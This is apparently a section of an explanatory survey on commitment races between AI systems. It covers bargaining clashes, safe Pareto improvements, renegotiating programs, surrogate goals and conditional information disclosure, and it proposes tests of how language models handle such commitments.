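In his main example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying by different standards of fairness. Suppose Ann's system and Bob's are dividing a resource, and Ann's can use all of it while Bob's can use only half. The Nash bargaining solution picks the division with the largest product of the two gains, which gives each system half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have gained, so Ann's system gets two-thirds of the resource and Bob's gets one-third. If Ann's system follows the second standard and Bob's the first, each treats what the other considers a fair request as bullying, and they fight.

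One objection is that capable systems would foresee this, but Kokotajlo replies that they might commit early, before they are wise enough to do so. Another is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He replies that an AI system could bind itself simply by changing its code, could prove more easily that it had done so, and might care less about its reputation. These are reasons to take the problem seriously, but they don't show how likely it is, and he says he isn't certain it is a big problem.

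A 2023 proposal called open-minded updatelessness addresses commitments made too early. An updateless agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation, so becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. When an open-minded updateless agent discovers a possibility it had never thought of, it switches to the plan it would have chosen at the start had it known of that possibility. It doesn't concede merely because it learns of the other side's demand. The proposal could free an agent from a foolish early commitment, provided that the agent can tell discovering a new possibility from learning of a demand, and that its opponent hasn't already acted on the old plan.

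*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes before committing, if it avoids reading or simulating the other's commitments in the meantime. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) This removes the race, but two commitments made without seeing each other may still clash, so the post also proposes a rule to limit the damage.

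Suppose that Ann and Bob each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half point of the other's share for every point their own share falls below 51%. The destruction stops when each has 47%, so they lose six points in total over a two-point overlap instead of losing the whole pie. The half-point penalty discourages greed. Without it, Ann could demand 70% in the hope that Bob was timid and still keep 49% if he wasn't.

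The rule works well only if the two demands don't add up to much more than 100%. By the same arithmetic, two demands of 60% would leave each player with 20%, and two demands of two-thirds would leave each with nothing.

Within days, the post's author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". Suppose Ann adds an exception for opponents who bound themselves to an ultimatum without foreseeing the exception. She gains whenever she meets such an opponent, and the exception can't have encouraged them, because they didn't foresee it. But if everyone adds this exception, players who commit to an ultimatum before thinking win again. One commenter replied that people who meet many inflexible opponents will come to suspect that they became inflexible on purpose, and will refuse them all. The author thought this might be right but was no longer confident that races to commit first end fairly. The original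 argument now supports only the claim that the rule can keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

### Making the clash cheaper

Another approach keeps the same demands but changes what happens when they clash. A Pareto improvement leaves at least one player better off and nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) calls a change safe if it leaves nobody worse off, however the game would otherwise have gone. The players therefore don't need to estimate how likely a clash is.

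In their example, two countries want the same desert, which has oil under it. Each appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or hold back, and can do either with or without an army. Having an army is better whatever the other side does, so both representatives will use one, and if both make demands there is a war. The countries can improve on this as follows:

1. They instruct their representatives to leave the armies at home and choose only between demanding and holding back.
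2. They pay the representatives as though two unarmed demands were as bad as a war.
3. The representatives now face the same table of payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices as before.
4. Each country makes its instruction conditional on the other's. If the other country doesn't give the matching instruction, its own representative demands the desert with an army.

| Who demands the desert | Countries' payoffs with armies | Representatives' payoffs under the new instructions | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions |
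|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first country | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second country | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Only the first row changes for the countries. Neither side has to soften its position or agree on what is fair, and each representative is as wary of a clash as before.

The argument depends on the third step. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives ignore dominated actions and play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions. But names can matter to people, who often coordinate on whatever stands out. The argument also requires that the representatives cannot make commitments of their own. There may also be several safe improvements that favour different players, in which case the players again face a bargaining problem over which one to choose.

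### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether players who do have beliefs about each other, and want the highest expected payoff, would each choose such an improvement for themselves. They build it into the programs. A renegotiating program contains an original program, such as "always Slot 1", and works like this:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it does what its original program would do.
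2. If so, it works out how the two original programs would play against each other.
3. If both renegotiating programs would replace that result with the same better one, it plays its part in the better one.
4. Otherwise, it sticks to the original result.

Suppose that Ann and Bob wrap their flat demands in programs that choose Slot 3 if the demands clash. Their demands still clash, but now they meet in Slot 3 and get 1 each instead of 0. This differs from backing down, because Bob can't make Ann's program accept Slot 2 by insisting on it.

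A player might still fear that others will treat a willingness to renegotiate as weakness. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming players are certain that if two programs don't end up renegotiating, each responds to the other as it would have responded to the other's original program. Adding renegotiation then never leaves Ann worse off, because either nothing changes or both programs move to an outcome at least as good.

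The yielding program in the Scheduling Game violates this assumption if we take its code literally. It yields only if the other program's text is exactly "always Slot 1". Ann's renegotiating program has a longer text, so Bob's program would pick Slot 2, hers would pick Slot 1, and she would lose the 3 she was hoping for. For the assumption to hold, Bob's program has to find the original demand within hers and respond to that.

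### A guaranteed minimum

Ann and Bob might also propose different replacements for the clash. If Ann will renegotiate only to Slot 1 and Bob only to Slot 2, they still clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, and the set can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning that no other outcome there is better for one player without being worse for the other.

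They prove that, under their assumptions, each player can expect at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes of the whole game. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are Slot 1, Slot 2 and random mixtures of the two. Each player's lowest payoff in these is 1, so the guarantee is 1 each, which Slot 3 provides.

The reasoning starts from a program that would leave Ann with less than 1 against some version of Bob. Suppose she adds to her acceptable set, against that version only, the outcomes that give her at least 1 and give him exactly 1. If he accepts none of them, nothing changes. If he accepts one, she does at least as well as before. She therefore has no reason to leave them out, and if Bob reasons in the same way, both sets contain Slot 3. (This shows only that adding the outcomes doesn't hurt, so the theorem also needs players to include them when they are indifferent.)

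The set has to depend on the opponent. If Ann offered Slot 3 to everyone, she might get 1 from a Bob who would otherwise have accepted a mixture worth 1.5 to her and 0.8 to him.

Bob also mustn't respond to her offer by refusing something else that he would have accepted. He has little reason to, because the offer gives him only 1, which he could have had by giving in to her completely. If she offered 2 each, Bob might refuse Slot 1 to get 2 instead of 1, so Ann would risk losing her favourite outcome. The guarantee is therefore only 1 each, half of what they would average with a shared coin. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players with certain beliefs will get no more than this minimum, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

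The guarantee is most valuable when conflict is much worse than surrender. Macé and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction, where the guarantee rules out annihilation if both sides would rather accept any demand than be annihilated. Renegotiation can still leave the two sides in conflict. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, one AI system demands half the influence over a successor's values, and another demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. If both renegotiate, they still fight for control, but without the device.

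### Doubts about the assumptions

Making a clash less harmful may encourage bigger demands. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 25% chance that Bob's program will yield. Without renegotiation, a flat demand is worth 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 to her, so she gives way and takes 1. If she instead expects any clash to end in Slot 3, demanding is worth 3 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 1.5, so she demands Slot 1. If Bob in fact makes a flat demand, he gets 1 instead of the 3 he would have got without renegotiation. Adding renegotiation was safe for any fixed pair of original programs, but it changed which program Ann chose.

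Bob may therefore want some assurance before he takes part. DiGiovanni describes two conditions that might give him this. Under participation independence, Ann's demand is the same whether or not Bob takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, Ann makes the same demand she would have made if she had known beforehand that Bob wouldn't take part. In the example, Ann meets the first condition, because she submits her program without seeing his, but she fails the second. The first condition is enough for the existing theorem. DiGiovanni says some researchers think the second matters too, though the argument for it is less clear.

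The agenda also questions the assumptions behind the theorem itself:

- **Timing.** The theorem requires the players to commit independently. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument survives without this, but DiGiovanni says it needs more checking. A player who could announce a commitment first might influence what the other chooses.
- **Punishment.** Bob might not examine Ann's program in detail. He could bargain harder with anyone who renegotiates at all, for fear that a closer look would expose him to exploitation.
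- **Unconditional offers.** In the published version, Ann's program offers its fallback to any program of the right general form. Bob has little to lose by insisting on Slot 2 during renegotiation if he can still fall back on Slot 3. Making the offer conditional on his not doing so seems to fix this, but nobody had yet confirmed it formally.
- **Verification.** Each side must be able to check what the other's program would have done in situations that didn't arise.

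Surrogate goals might avoid the last requirement. An agent gives its successor an extra goal that nobody really values, and the successor gives in to threats against this goal as readily as to threats against its real ones. If the extra goal is slightly easier to threaten, an opponent will threaten it instead, and carrying out the threat will destroy nothing important. The opponent would need to verify only the goal. But DiGiovanni notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, so timing matters here too.

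### Revealing a secret only to an opponent who is bound

The Scheduling Game has no private information, but many negotiations do. In Fearon's war example, Bob offered a strong Ann too little because he couldn't tell that she was strong. If a strong Ann could prove her strength, she would normally do so, and Bob could then infer from silence that Ann was weak.

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) consider a case where proof is dangerous to the player who gives it. With the earlier numbers, a strong Ann expects 0.5 from war and Bob expects 0.3. Suppose Bob's inspectors would also discover which of Ann's two bases is her weak point. If he made a surprise attack on that base, he would gain 0.1 and she would lose 0.3. If he attacked the other base, he would lose 0.2. Without an inspection he would have to guess, and he would lose 0.05 on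 average, so he wouldn't attack. After an inspection he would know which base to attack, and he would do it. Even if he then offered Ann 0.5 of the territory, the attack would leave her with 0.2, which is less than she expects from war. She therefore refuses the inspection, and they go to war.

Conditional disclosure removes the danger. Ann's program reveals her secrets only to a program that is bound not to attack and to offer her, say, 0.6 if she is strong. She then gets 0.6 and Bob gets 0.4, which is better for both than war. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any achievable payoffs, including efficient ones, that give each player at least what they could expect if the others tried to punish them.

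Two programs that each wait for the other to reveal something could wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with a version of Oesterheld's simulating program that occasionally reveals its information and cooperates without checking. A shared random signal makes both programs do this at the same time, so the simulations stop. If the chance of skipping the check is 1%, a player can exploit this by using a different program, but gains at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

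Sharing code creates its own risk, because Ann's code might contain the secret she wants to protect. One proposed remedy is a secure box in which copies of the two agents inspect each other and report only the agreed results. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

### From theory to language models

These results apply to idealised agents that can read each other's programs, verify commitments perfectly and, in most of the models, know each other's payoffs. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and ability to commit that their theorem requires. Laws that take effect only if other countries pass matching ones would be a partial substitute.

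DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda sets out plans to test whether language models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, first in conversations and later in negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. For current models, the agenda gives only an informal impression that they are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material, though they help with some tasks. This is evidence about how well they handle the theory, but it doesn't show how they would bargain.

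The Scheduling Game would allow a more direct test. A model could choose whether to read its opponent's program before submitting its own, and the experimenters could vary whether the opponent would find out that it looked. A model that accounted for the value of ignorance would read the program when the opponent would not find out, and would sometimes decline when the opponent would find out and could leave it worse off for having looked.
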